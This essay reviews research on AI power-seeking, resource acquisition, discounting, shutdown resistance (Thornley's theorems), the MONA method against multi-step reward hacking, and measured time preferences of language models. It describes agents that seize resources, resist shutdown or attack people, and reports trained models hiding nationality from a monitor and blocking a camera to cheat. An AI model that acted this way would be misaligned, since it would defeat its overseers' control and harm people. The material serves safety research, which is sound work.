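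At γ = 1, the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only where it ends up matters. Turner and colleagues prove that such agents tend to end up in larger sets of the states or loops they can stay in for ever, and that access to more of these states or loops usually means more power. These theorems apply to many more environments than the theorem that requires an exact copy. Power changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. The paper leaves open whether the results about which actions are best also hold when γ is close to 1.

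Resources and other agents do not appear in any of the theorems. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents in the environment. They call this an extrapolation from their results, which they say do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

### A fully patient agent has nothing to gain

A later result makes the conjecture harder to express in terms of this measure. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that if an agent with γ = 1 can stay in its current state, no other action gives it more expected power. The agent can make the same move later and reach the same states, and at γ = 1 the delay does not reduce their value to the agent.

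By this measure, a fully patient factory owner gains no power by spending a century building machines, because the owner had the ability to build them from the start. The owner's power falls only if that ability is lost. Less patient agents can gain power by moving to a new state, but only slowly. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no single step can raise expected power by more than 0.01.

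The measure assumes that the agent knows the best route to everything. For an agent that is still learning, Turner and colleagues suggest averaging over the plans it would actually follow. In one example, five final states are reachable, but only two of an astronomical number of actions lead to two of them. An agent that acts at random gets 1/2 on average. Once it knows how to reach three of the states, it gets 3/4, and once it knows how to reach all five, it gets 5/6. So even a fully patient agent can gain power in this broader sense by learning.

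A state can also have high power even though most goals give the agent no reason to visit it. In another example, the agent can go north to a state from which it can reach three final states, or north-east to a state from which it can reach only two of them. With random rewards and γ = 1, the northern state has a power of 3/4 and the other has 2/3. The agent goes north only a third of the time, when the third final state is the best, because going north is a detour on the way to the other two. Turner compares power to money, which a consumer earns in order to spend.

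### When an agent leaves a region alone

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) represents resources directly. It divides the universe into regions, and at each step the agent chooses an action in every region. Actions can require, use up or produce resources, and the agent can use resources from one region in another. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states, so it doesn't depend on how long the agent takes to reach them.

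Suppose the agent does not care what happens in region h. If gathering resources there yields at least as much as it uses, and the resources gained allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, then every optimal plan gathers resources in h. The agent may use resources up front, as when building solar panels takes energy that the panels later replace, but only resources that the rest of the plan leaves idle. The result still holds if the agent cares about h, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the difference in value between the best and worst states of h.

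A toy universe illustrates this. Each region contains cells marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can gain one unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns that cell into an X. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and may care more about some regions than others.

Suppose region h has four 1s and the only other region has four 0s. Without touching h, the agent can burn two of the 0s and turn the other two into 1s. If it burns everything in h instead, it can turn all four 0s into 1s. An agent that doesn't care about h will therefore burn it. If a 1 in h is worth w to the agent and a 1 elsewhere is worth 1, burning h loses 4w and gains 2, so the agent leaves h alone only if w is at least 1/2.

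In this example, h is already in the state the agent wants. If h had contained 0s, an agent that cared about h would have changed or burned nearly all of them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent caring about a region is not enough to protect the people in it, because the agent may want the region in a state that those people don't want.

They also reply to the suggestion that a powerful AI would ignore the Earth because there is so much more energy in space. Taking resources from one place does not prevent the agent from taking them from another, so it has reason to take the Earth's resources if collecting them yields more than it uses. These resources include sunlight, of which a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules a day. The model also allows the agent to trade with people, but the agent prefers trade only while it brings in more than force would.

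The reply is strongest for an agent that is indifferent to delay, as in the model. In the example with four cells in each region, stripping h doubles the number of 1s. An agent that discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, and had to finish stripping h before it could benefit from any of the 1s, would accept a delay of at most 13 steps. An agent that can work on both regions at once, like the one that sends out probes while most of its resources make paperclips, gives up much less.

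### Whether counting goals predicts anything

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help with many goals but doubts that AI would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. He says that money would help him, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Anyone arguing that AI will seize power must therefore show that AI lacks comparable values or that those values are too weak to stop it.

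Thorstad first objects that the theorems support a different premise, since they mainly concern keeping options open and avoiding dead ends. Resisting shutdown would make an AI harder to stop if it were already trying to disempower people, but it does not explain why the AI would try. Such an AI does seek power as the paper defines it, but so does an agent that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales, because it also needs the ability to achieve its goal.

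The second challenge is that the threat would be easy to remove. Thorstad imagines replacing the dead end with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move between any two states but can never leave the network. The states are harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the two rooms offer, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

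Suppose a very patient agent has to choose between the right room, with its two corners, and a Dreamland of 98 states. If the states have independent random rewards, the best of the hundred is in Dreamland 98 per cent of the time. A defender of the theorems who accepts this result must also accept that designers could make AI harmless by teaching it about Dreamland. The defender could instead object that a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another. If the agent values them all alike, Dreamland is better than both corners only a third of the time. In that case, the number of states in a region is a poor guide to how many goals favour it, and the original argument relied on that number.

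This is a serious problem for arguments that count states, but not for the claim that a paperclip maximiser would gather resources, because Dreamland is of no use to such an agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't count states either, since their result covers every utility function that meets its conditions. Thorstad criticises their model separately, in a longer version of the paper.

The third challenge concerns the shuffling of rewards. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that does not mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more shuffles that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, an AI that learned its values from reasonably good training may be very unlikely to end up with a random shuffle of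 them.

Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged part of this, noting that some shuffles may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Turner later extended the results from optimal agents to a wide range of decision-making procedures that designers can redirect by changing their parameters. He showed that the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake. The extension helps answer the objection that real agents are rarely optimal, but it does not show which settings training would produce, and Thorstad's third challenge depends on that.

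### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an AI's desires might be random, and finds that even then they would not favour gathering resources. Gallow rejects Bostrom's inference that because resources would be useful to agents, agents are likely to pursue them. For example, being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow doesn't think the money is worth the time it would take to make or the risk of failing.

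An agent's goal can give it a reason to hurry even if it has no general preference for earlier benefits. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent called Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving her own mind would delay the delivery.

Gallow then gives Sia an independent random desire for each complete way the world could go. In any decision between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, so she is no more likely to gather resources than to leave them alone. With three or more acts, she is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. If an act has an equal chance of leading to any of four worlds, its value to her is the average of theirs, which varies half as much as the value of an act certain to lead to one world. The uncertain act is therefore less likely to be the best of several. In one of Gallow's examples,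 this bias gives three acts probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being chosen.

When an agent makes a series of decisions, Gallow finds two more biases, one towards preserving its current desires and one towards acts that allow more choices later. The second bias is the closest to power-seeking, but Gallow denies that it is power-seeking in any ordinary sense. More options take longer to consider and can provoke resentment and competition. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might close off options, since it could leave fewer agents to interact with.

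The result depends heavily on what counts as a random desire. A goal such as "as many paperclips as possible" ranks an enormous number of possible worlds by a single quantity, and picking each world's value separately would almost never produce such a ranking. Gallow's calculation is a good reason not to expect resource-gathering from an agent we know nothing about. But it gives no reason to doubt that an agent trained to maximise profit or output would gather resources, because those goals also rank worlds by a single quantity.

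### Where power gives no ranking

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. To avoid assuming a discounted sum of rewards, Tarsney considers agents that make a finite series of choices and can have any utility function over the final outcomes. The utility function is random, and Tarsney assumes that swapping outcomes does not change its probability, that no range of utility functions is impossible, and that the agent almost certainly cares about something.

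In this framework, an agent has more power in a position from which it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. More money, energy or computing power might extend the range in this way, though Tarsney admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

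Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. Gaining an ability is never a disadvantage if the agent gives up nothing for it, but the same is true of gaining any other object, such as birthday candles. Tarsney agrees that the proofs are elementary but points out that they have consequences for behaviour, since an agent that prefers a more powerful position will give something up or take some risk to reach it. The results also cover free information, which never reduces what an agent can do because the agent can always act as if it had not learned anything.

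Real choices nearly always open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of random agents in every case. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome and gets an equal chance of each of the other nine. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent, which leaves the others at about 8 per cent each.

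| Agent | Utility if it rules one out | Utility if it raises one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likes every outcome except one | 1 | 0.92 |
| Likes only one outcome | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from disaster, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of its favourite outcome. Nobody can predict which position a random agent would choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

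The same problem affects an agent that has to choose between gathering resources and using them now. If the date of a benefit is part of the outcome, an agent that gathers first gives up every outcome in which it benefits this year, while an agent that uses its resources now may give up larger benefits later. Neither choice leaves open every outcome that the other does. Gathering resources can add to the agent's options without removing any only if dates don't matter to the agent.

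Tarsney thinks that power is a better guide when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. This is close to the best possible position whatever the agent wants, so most agents would find it tempting unless they already expected to do very well without it or the attempt required giving up a great deal. The theorems predict much less in a world with many strong competitors, where no agent can hope for such control. One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. In Tarsney's example, each member of a group ordering pizza would defer to anyone who suggested a topping, so each has absolute power over the order.

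Even nearly absolute power may not be worth a long wait. Suppose the best possible outcome has a utility of 1, and an agent that first spends time gathering resources has an 80 per cent chance of achieving it and gets 0 if it fails. If the agent could instead have a utility of 0.4 now, it should wait up to about 69 years at a discount rate of 1 per cent, or 14 years at 5 per cent. If it could have 0.75 now, those limits fall to about six years and just over one year.

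## Would an impatient agent be safer?

If an agent turns down power that takes too long to gain, designers might make it safer by making it very impatient. One proposal, from an online discussion of AI safety, is to set a half-life for the agent's utility, which is the time it takes for the weight on a benefit to fall by half. A discount rate of 5 per cent a year corresponds to a half-life of about 14 years. Designers would give an experimental agent a much shorter half-life, perhaps one second, and lengthen it as they grew more confident in the agent's goals.

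Its example is a paperclip maximiser that could make a ten-minute phone call to start a scheme to take over the world. The scheme would yield an astronomical number of clips, but only after half a year. If the agent's discounting half-life is short enough, those clips count for so little that it skips the call and keeps making clips in the ordinary way.

The proposal also includes an estimate of how long a scheme must take to be unattractive. The Earth contains about 6 × 10²⁷ grams of matter. If we allow somewhat more for the benefit of working undisturbed, control of the world is worth about 10³⁰ clips, or roughly 2¹⁰⁰. One clip today is therefore worth slightly more than control of the world 100 half-lives from now, which is a little over three months if the half-life is one day. The limit depends only weakly on the size of the prize, since a prize of 10⁶⁰ clips would double it to 200 half-lives.

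The length of the phone call also matters little if the agent has to stop making clips during it. If the agent makes a clip every second, a ten-minute call means 600 fewer clips, and the agent should call only if its half-life is longer than about two days. If the call took one second, the limit would be about 1.8 days. But if the call doesn't reduce the number of clips made in the meantime, perhaps because the agent has spare equipment that cannot help to make clips, it should call however short its half-life is.

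An agent that discounts exponentially would have no reason to stop discounting, though one reader objected that a competent agent would find the discounting a hindrance and remove it. The discounting is part of what the agent wants, and removing it would only bring more paperclips at dates the agent hardly cares about. A hyperbolic discounter, however, would have reason to change its discount weights.

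Another advocate argued for steep discounting on economic grounds. Patient agents reinvest what they earn, so they may come to own most of the world, leaving people with little to offer them. An impatient agent spends its earnings and has to keep working for more. A critic replied that a sufficiently powerful machine would achieve its goals whatever its discount rate.

### Gains that come quickly

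Discounting deters slow schemes but has little effect on fast ones. If seizing a neighbour's steel takes an hour, an agent with a half-life of one day discounts the steel's value by less than 3 per cent. The agent will also invest in anything that grows faster than its discount rate. In the factory with no final date, this means it builds machines whenever its resources double in less than one half-life. With a one-day half-life, it would ignore a factory that doubles every month but keep expanding one that doubles every twelve hours.

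Slower growth can also continue if it doesn't interrupt production. If each new machine makes clips from the start and helps build the next one, a long series of plans lasting a few minutes each may produce as much growth as one plan lasting years.

Impatience also weakens some ordinary reasons for good behaviour. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit from each day of honest trade, and could gain an extra 5 units today by cheating its partners, who would then never deal with it again. If its daily discount factor is γ, future trade is worth γ/(1 − γ) units today, so the agent stays honest only if γ is above 5/6, which corresponds to a half-life of 3.8 days. With a half-life of one day, it cheats. This counts against the economic case for steep discounting, because the impatience that makes an agent invest less also makes it care less about losing future business.

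### Clips sent to the past

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, has argued that an AI with a 5 per cent discount rate would have a nearly infinite incentive to spend all its resources on attempting time travel, because the weight it gives to outcomes keeps rising the further back in time they occur.

A steeper discount rate makes this worse. At 5 per cent a year, the agent must send a clip back about 1,400 years for it to count 10³⁰ times as much as a clip made today. If a clip's value halves each day, 100 days is enough. A one in 10³⁰ chance of sending 10³⁰ clips back 100 days is then worth about as much as 10³⁰ clips today.

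Time travel would also remove the expected safety benefit of impatience. The agent weights each paperclip by when it arrives, so it loses nothing by spending centuries gathering resources if it can eventually send the clips to the same date in the past. It could then have reason to take over the world slowly.

Giving past dates no more weight than the present solves only part of the problem. Today's agent would still want its later self to send clips back to today, because those clips would count in full while the resources used to send them would hardly count. A designer could make the agent certain that time travel is impossible, or put a ceiling on its total utility. With a ceiling, a one-in-10³⁰ chance can add at most 10⁻³⁰ of the maximum to the agent's expected utility. The argument is therefore as much a problem for unbounded utility as for discounting.

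### Harm that comes late

A short horizon can also make an agent careless. An AI whose horizon ends after a thousand years would accept an action that destroys the galaxy, as long as the destruction comes in year 1,001. Discounting has a similar effect, except that the agent's concern for the future fades gradually instead of ending at a fixed date. An agent that discounts with a half-life of one day would not give up one clip today to gain 10³⁰ clips in 100 days, or to prevent the loss of that many.

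This objection matters most for agents with reasonably good goals. A paperclip maximiser doesn't care about people in any year, so a patient one would protect them only while they were useful. But suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and does care about the people nearby. If its discounting had a short half-life, it would still dump waste that would poison their water next year, if that saved a little money today.

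The designers of an experimental agent could supply the foresight it lacks by watching for delayed harm themselves and forbidding actions that might cause it.

### Foresight from a supervisor

A training method developed at Google DeepMind divides the work in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine short-sighted training with a supervisor's judgement of longer-term effects. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the discounted sum of all the rewards that follow. MONA adjusts it to increase only

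immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is the supervisor's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The training itself uses a discount factor of γ = 0. The agent can still learn to carry out long tasks, but only by steps whose value the supervisor can see in advance.

MONA aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want, and the multi-step kind takes at least two actions that work only in combination. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to influence only the immediate result of its action and the reward for it. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to influence later states and rewards. The immediate reward includes approval, so a MONA agent could still gain by making a bad action look good to its supervisor.

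They compared the two methods in three environments, using the same rewards for both.

In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. It received one reward for correct test cases and another for a program that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second reward easy to get. Its training score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, its training score was lower but its programs were better. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, because it was otherwise too good at such problems to have much room to improve.

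In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the rewritten text described the finances more favourably when the applicant was Welsh than when she was English. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA model got roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and the switch did not affect its score.

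The monitor may not have caused the concealment. The same team later found that ordinary training produced almost the same result when an error in the code rewarded mentions of nationality. They suspect that the model's earlier safety training had made it reluctant to mention nationality, so it learned a less obvious way to pass on the information.

The third environment was a grid in which an agent pushed blocks into a hole. It gained 1 point for each block and lost 0.01 for every other step. A camera monitored the hole, and the game ended when it detected a block going in, but the agent could use one block to obstruct the camera and then score twice. With accurate approval, an agent trained one step at a time pushed in a single block, as intended, while agents trained over longer horizons learned to obstruct the camera. When the researchers added errors to the approval, agents with very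 short horizons often failed the task, but an intermediate horizon could produce good results without cheating. In a later test, MONA also removed the cheating from an agent that had already learned it.

An agent with an intermediate horizon counts the rewards within a fixed number of steps, adds approval for what comes afterwards, and ignores all later rewards. Unlike a discounting agent, it can value the near future highly and still have no direct incentive to affect anything beyond the limit. But the window moves forward with each step, which can make the agent disagree with its later self, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that the effects of an intermediate horizon are hard to predict.

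The approval must come from the supervisor's judgement of a plan, not from the plan's actual results. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make the final decision and used the outcome as approval. The model being trained soon learned to pass nationality on to the copy.

This restriction limits what an agent can learn. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be difficult, if not impossible, to get such a move from MONA, because a supervisor would not have seen its value beforehand. In early 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and advised developers to improve monitoring first.

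The experiments support the claim that short-sighted training can remove a specific incentive. They are weaker evidence about long schemes, since both language-model environments had only two steps. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers, so supervisors need to divide a task into steps small enough for them to judge. It makes the training short-sighted, which doesn't necessarily make the agent impatient. A model may have learned long-term aims elsewhere, and might pursue them even if its latest training gave it no reward for doing so.

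### The price of patience

Impatience makes an agent less useful. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) seeks an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley's Third Theorem suggests that an agent patient enough to be useful will sometimes interfere with the button, even though doing so takes time and energy that it could use for its goal.

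The theorem represents a history by the agent's utility at each step. For example, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means 6 units at step 1, 2 units at step 2 and shutdown at step 3. The theorem assumes four conditions:

- **Option set independence:** The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- **Pareto indifference:** It is indifferent between histories with the same utility at every step and shutdown at the same step.
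- **Completeness:** Given any two options, it prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.

The agent must also be minimally patient. This means that in at least one case it would accept less utility at an earlier step in return for more at a later one, and would refuse a trade in the other direction. Leaving out any steps that stay the same, its preferences run

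⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ over ⟨i, j⟩ over ⟨i + e, j − le⟩.

Here e is the amount given up or gained at the earlier step, and k and l measure the change at the later one. An agent that discounts by γ per step has both preferences if k and l are greater than 1/γ. Any discount factor above zero therefore allows minimal patience if the later gains and losses can be large enough.

The proof compares carrying on, ⟨i, j⟩, with shutting down at the second step, ⟨i, shutdown⟩. By completeness, there are three possibilities:

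- If the agent prefers to carry on, it likes ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ better still. By transitivity, it prefers this to shutting down, so it would give up e at the first step to avoid shutdown at the second.
- If it prefers to shut down, it also prefers shutting down to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩, which is worse than carrying on. It would therefore forgo e at the first step to bring about shutdown at the second.
- If it is indifferent, both results follow.

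In Thornley's example, an agent wants to discover facts. To be even modestly useful, it should prefer discovering 101 facts at step 2 to discovering 50 at step 1. Suppose it shuts down at step 3 in either case, so it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩. Suppose also that it is indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩, because it discovers nothing at step 2 in either. It then prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩, which means it would give up 50 facts at step 1 to avoid being shut down at step 2.

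Any agent that discounts exponentially with γ above 0.495 has this preference. The table shows the most that agents with different discount factors would give up at step 1 to stay on, if they could discover 101 facts at each later step.

| Discount factor per step | To stay on for one more step | To stay on for ever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 facts | 11 facts |
| 0.5 | 50 facts | 101 facts |
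| 0.9 | 91 facts | 909 facts |
| 0.99 | 100 facts | 9,999 facts |

A more patient agent would give up only slightly more for a single extra step, but far more for a long future. An agent with no patience would give up nothing, but it would be nearly useless. A step lasts only as long as one action, so Thornley expects an agent that cared about nothing beyond the next step would seem to us to be "flailing wildly".

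The theorem concerns how much the agent would give up in order to interfere, so designers might still rely on impatience if they could make interference require a larger sacrifice. They would have to increase that sacrifice as they made the agent more patient. The example also depends on how much the agent gains by staying on. It gives up 50 facts to get 101, and would not do so if another step could yield only 40.

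Thornley considers training the agent to dislike interfering with the button, but doubts that designers could be confident that this dislike was general and strong enough. A patient agent might interfere even if it strongly disliked doing so.

### What a shutdown request tells the agent

These results treat the agent's opinion of its own future as fixed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that people who ask an agent to shut down also give it information. He is replying to Thornley's First Theorem, under which an agent that prefers to stay on will try to prevent shutdown if it loses nothing by trying, but his point is also relevant to the Third Theorem.

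Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which picks up something unpleasant on a walk and drops it when he asks. The dog would normally rather eat the thing than leave it, but prefers to leave it once asked. Similarly, an agent might generally prefer to stay on but prefer to shut down when asked. The request is evidence that staying on could have terrible results, especially if people can express how worried they are. An agent that cares about human wishes may also dislike disobeying a request even if it expects no other harm.

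Suppose the agent in the example also wants to avoid accidents, and considers a serious one as bad as losing 10,000 facts. If it hardly discounts and the request convinces it that staying on carries more than about a 0.5 per cent risk of such an accident, it will no longer give up 50 facts to stay on. But an agent that cares only about facts has no such reason to stop, unless the accident would also prevent discoveries. Thorstad accepts that the argument fails for agents that don't care about people or are badly confused about what they want. He argues that anyone who expects such agents needs to defend that assumption, and that the difficulty of making an AI do exactly what we want is not enough, since his dog does not always do what he wants either but is no danger to him.

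A steep discount rate would weaken this reply. If the accident would happen 100 steps from now and the agent discounts by 0.9 per step, the possible loss of 10,000 facts counts as only 0.27 facts today. Even a request that convinced the agent the accident was certain would barely affect its decision. An impatient agent gains less by staying on, but it also has less reason to act on warnings about the future.

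Another approach is to keep the agent patient but remove its interest in how long it stays on. Thornley has proposed dropping the completeness condition, so that the agent has preferences only between histories of the same length. Thorstad describes experiments on this idea in which Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins on a grid where pressing a button made the game longer. The agents learned to choose randomly between short and long games and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose.

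Thorstad objects that such agents can lose a great deal, because they will often choose a short game even if a long one offers far more coins. If the short game yields 1 coin and the long one 100, an agent that chooses each half the time gets 50.5 on average. With two equally likely lengths, the agent always gets, on average, at least half of what the best choice would yield. With ten, it might get only a tenth. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely the agent would otherwise be to resist shutdown.

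### Goals that are easy to satisfy

Designers could also try to reduce the agent's need for resources by limiting what it wants, for example to a few paperclips. But the agent can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so Bostrom's agent that wants 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources to test the clips again.

Suppose that each test cuts the chance of an undetected mistake to a tenth. The gain from another test soon becomes tiny, but it never reaches zero. If the chance of a mistake starts at 1, an agent that loses a millionth of the value of success with each test will stop after six tests, while an agent that loses nothing will never stop. People stop checking partly because they have other things to do, but an agent with a single goal may have no other use for its time.

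Discounting would not stop the agent from checking for mistakes either. The agent would value correcting a mistake next year less than correcting it today, but it would still place some value on the correction, so it would keep checking if it had nothing else to do.

Limiting a goal to a small area has a similar weakness. Bostrom considers an agent that cares only about a small region, such as the space its home planet occupies. It could still use resources from elsewhere to build defences for that region and computers to plan how best to use it. If gathering those resources takes little enough effort, the agent will gather them even when each addition helps very little.

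Gallow's agent, which wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, would not stop to gather resources on the way. But after delivering the milk, it may want to make sure that it did. Its goal limits how long it wants to spend on the delivery but sets no date after which it stops caring whether the milk was delivered.

A deadline does set a time after which the agent can stop. If its goal is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing it does after that can affect whether it succeeded, so it has no reason to keep checking. This cut-off is useful, but it is also dangerous because the agent doesn't care about later harm, such as whether its driving leaves the road blocked in the eleventh minute.

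A repeating goal, such as making exactly ten million clips every year, might also discourage endless checking. Seizing the Earth's resources to recount this year's clips could provoke people to resist, which would probably threaten next year's clips more than a counting error would. But this only holds if the agent can't easily overcome resistance. If the goal repeats forever, the agent also has a reason to build up reserves to protect its long future.

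Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers agents that could threaten humanity but could not be confident of winning. Such an agent would compare the expected utility of cooperating with that of attacking, allowing for the chance that the attack fails. Shulman suggests building systems whose demands people could meet with few resources, and making credible commitments that narrow the difference in utility between cooperation and a successful attack.

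Suppose people offer an agent enough steel for 99 million clips now. If it attacks and wins, it gets 10³⁰ clips, and if it loses, it gets none. The table shows how likely victory must be for attacking to be the better choice.

| Agent | Chance of victory needed |
| --- | --- |
| Utility equal to the number of clips, no discounting | 1 in 10²² |
| The same utility, half-life of one day, victory takes 60 days | About 1 in 8,800 |
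| The same utility and half-life, victory takes 100 days | Never attacks |
| Utility of n/(n + 1,000,000), no discounting | 99% |

Steep discounting deters an attack very well if victory takes 100 days, but much less well if it takes 60. The agent with limited utility is cautious however quickly it could win, because the offer already gives it 99 per cent of the utility it could ever have. But it is only this cautious if it trusts the offer. If it sees a 10 per cent chance that people will break their promise and leave it with nothing, it will attack once its chance of victory reaches 89 per cent.

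## Time preferences measured in language models

Unlike the agents in the earlier calculations, language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have no assigned discount rate. Researchers have to infer one from the models' choices, often using questions that economists first asked people.

### A thousand dollars now or more later

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 paid 1 to 60 months later. For each delay, they fitted a curve to a model's choices to estimate the later sum it would choose as often as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000, a dollar at that delay is worth 50 cents today. They then checked whether an exponential or a hyperbolic discount curve fit these values better.

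The hyperbolic curve closely fitted the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, while the exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across models, as general ability increased, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit worsened. The main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so this trend may not hold for models in general.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on future value. That is true for very long delays, since a hyperbolic curve eventually lies above any exponential one. But over the five years they tested, the shape of a model's discount curve is weak evidence of its patience. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per year values a dollar in five years at 17 cents, while an exponential discounter at 5 per cent per year values it at 78 cents.

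Every question also included an immediate payment, so the experiment could not detect whether a model's choices reverse as a payment comes closer. Some should reverse if the curve is hyperbolic and the model applies it afresh at each decision.

### Choosing for a user

In *EconEvals* (2025), 16 models chose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum later. Each model answered every question 20 times, with the options in reverse order half the time. For six of the models, the table shows the yearly interest rate that best matches each model's choices.

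| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | All delays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 11.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% |

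GPT-5 discounts at nearly the same rate over every delay, although the trend in *Utility Engineering* would suggest a more hyperbolic curve for a more capable model. GPT-4o's rate falls, but mostly between delays of one month and six months. GPT-4o may be applying a constant rate plus a small one-off deduction for any delay, whatever its length. A constant rate of 5.5 per cent and a deduction of 56 cents would produce rates of 12.2, 6.6, 6.1 and 5.6 per cent, which are close to the measured ones.

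Gemini 3 Pro Preview's explanations support this reading. In one of 20 trials, it chose $100 now over $105 in a month, turning down a return of about 59 per cent a year. Its reasons were that the payer might default, the user might forget to claim the money, and keeping track of the payment might be more trouble than $5 was worth. A perfectly patient assistant could give the same reasons. GPT-5's rate may not reflect a time preference either, because it is close to what safe dollar investments paid at the time. A model that only compared each offer with a savings account would make much the same choices.

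All 15 models tested this way chose correctly at least 94 per cent of the time when the prompt stated the interest rate to use. Their own discount rates therefore matter mainly when the user gives no guidance.

Another questionnaire gives much higher rates. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used the Kirby questionnaire, a set of 27 choices between money now and more money later. The human comparison group had a hyperbolic k of about 0.013 per day, and the models' values were three to eight times lower. The models therefore appear more patient than people, but their values still imply rates of roughly 60 to 160 per cent a year for money due soon. The two tests used different models and different questions, so a rate from one is a poor guide to choices in the other.

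### How much the wording matters

Adding a user's name to the *EconEvals* prompt made no significant difference to the rates. Across 36 names and six models, the choice of model explained 98 per cent of the variation.

Larger changes to the prompt can have larger effects. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models choices between payments of about 20 cents a few weeks apart, and varied the role or instructions. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini became more patient when told to be future-oriented or to act as a finance minister, and less patient when told to imagine a national disaster. GPT-4o discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented. No model's choices changed when it was told that it lived in Iran, the United States or Europe. Grok-3 and Gemma gave identical answers in every trial, which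 looks more like a fixed way of answering than a stable preference.

The language of the prompt can also affect models' answers. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), six models decided whether to accept inconveniences such as lost time for payments between €0.10 and €1,000, and switching from English changed their answers more than any other variation. But Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o ranked a wide range of outcomes similarly in seven languages. These results are compatible because a model may prefer €50 to €5 in every language but demand different sums for the same wait.

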